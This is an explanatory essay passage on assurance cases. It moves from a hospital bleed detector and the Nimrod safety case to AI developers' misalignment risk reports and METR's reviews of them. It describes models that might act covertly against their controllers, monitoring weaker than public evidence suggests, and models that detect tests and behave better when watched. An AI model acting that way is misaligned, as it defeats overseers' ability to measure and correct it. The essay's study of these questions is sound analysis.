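An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One that covers only safety is usually called a safety case, and the new UN rules for automated vehicles require one. Assurance cases can combine test results with evidence about process, which makes them the most flexible candidate for a common method.

A hospital might start from the claim that its bleed detector is acceptably safe for reordering emergency head scans. That claim depends on several narrower ones, each with its own evidence:

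- The detector finds enough bleeds on this hospital's scanners (a local test on 300 bleeds).
- A radiologist still reads every unflagged scan in time (time stamps from the reading list).
- Someone would notice if the detector got worse (a monthly audit, and a record of what happened after the last one).

An outsider with no medical training can check much of this argument. They can see whether the narrower claims together would establish the main one, and whether each piece of evidence is about the claim it supports. A test on another hospital's scanners, for example, would not show that the system works on this hospital's. The outsider can also see how doubts add up. If the main claim needs five independent claims to be true, and the hospital is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 77% sure of the main claim.

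But the outsider probably wouldn't notice a missing hazard. Only someone who knows about head injuries would ask whether reading flagged scans first delays patients with other urgent conditions, such as a stroke caused by a clot. The outsider also can't say what "acceptably safe" should mean.

A well-organised argument can also be wrong from the beginning. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. It concluded that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to support that assumption. The structure of an assurance case makes such reasoning easier to find if someone independent looks for it.

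### Systems without a home sector

A general-purpose AI model has no established set of uses to sample from, and no regulator has decades of accident reports on it. Some risks that concern developers, such as a model working against the people who control it, are not specific to any sector. Without a sector's method to follow, developers have started to write something close to an assurance case.

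Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment. The claims express likelihood in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", whereas IEC 61508 would use a rate per hour.

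The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the models Anthropic had in July posed low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

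The assessors accepted the conclusion but found much of the argument for it too weak. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited would not apply to a more capable model. That model would need to be safe for some other reason, and they found the evidence for the other reasons inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR later reviewed a different section, on the risks of automating AI research, with much more access, including extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that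 the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's greater access did not give outside readers more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanies that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take them largely on trust, as a buyer does with a certificate whose test results are confidential. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

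In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to. Anthropic's eight claims are a step towards the structured claims that Cotra finds missing, but other companies have not agreed to argue for the same claims, and no standard defines what evidence would be enough.

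Statistical testing is less useful for a language model than for a bleed detector. The 3/*n* rule requires trials that resemble real use. A bleed detector processes a scan the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report and notes that it may happen more often than the company believes. If so, even a million clean trials could provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. Nuclear engineers also have to judge the risk of disasters too rare to count, but they can test pumps and valves separately and have long records of how each one fails. Nobody has comparable records of how a general-purpose model might act against its supervisors.
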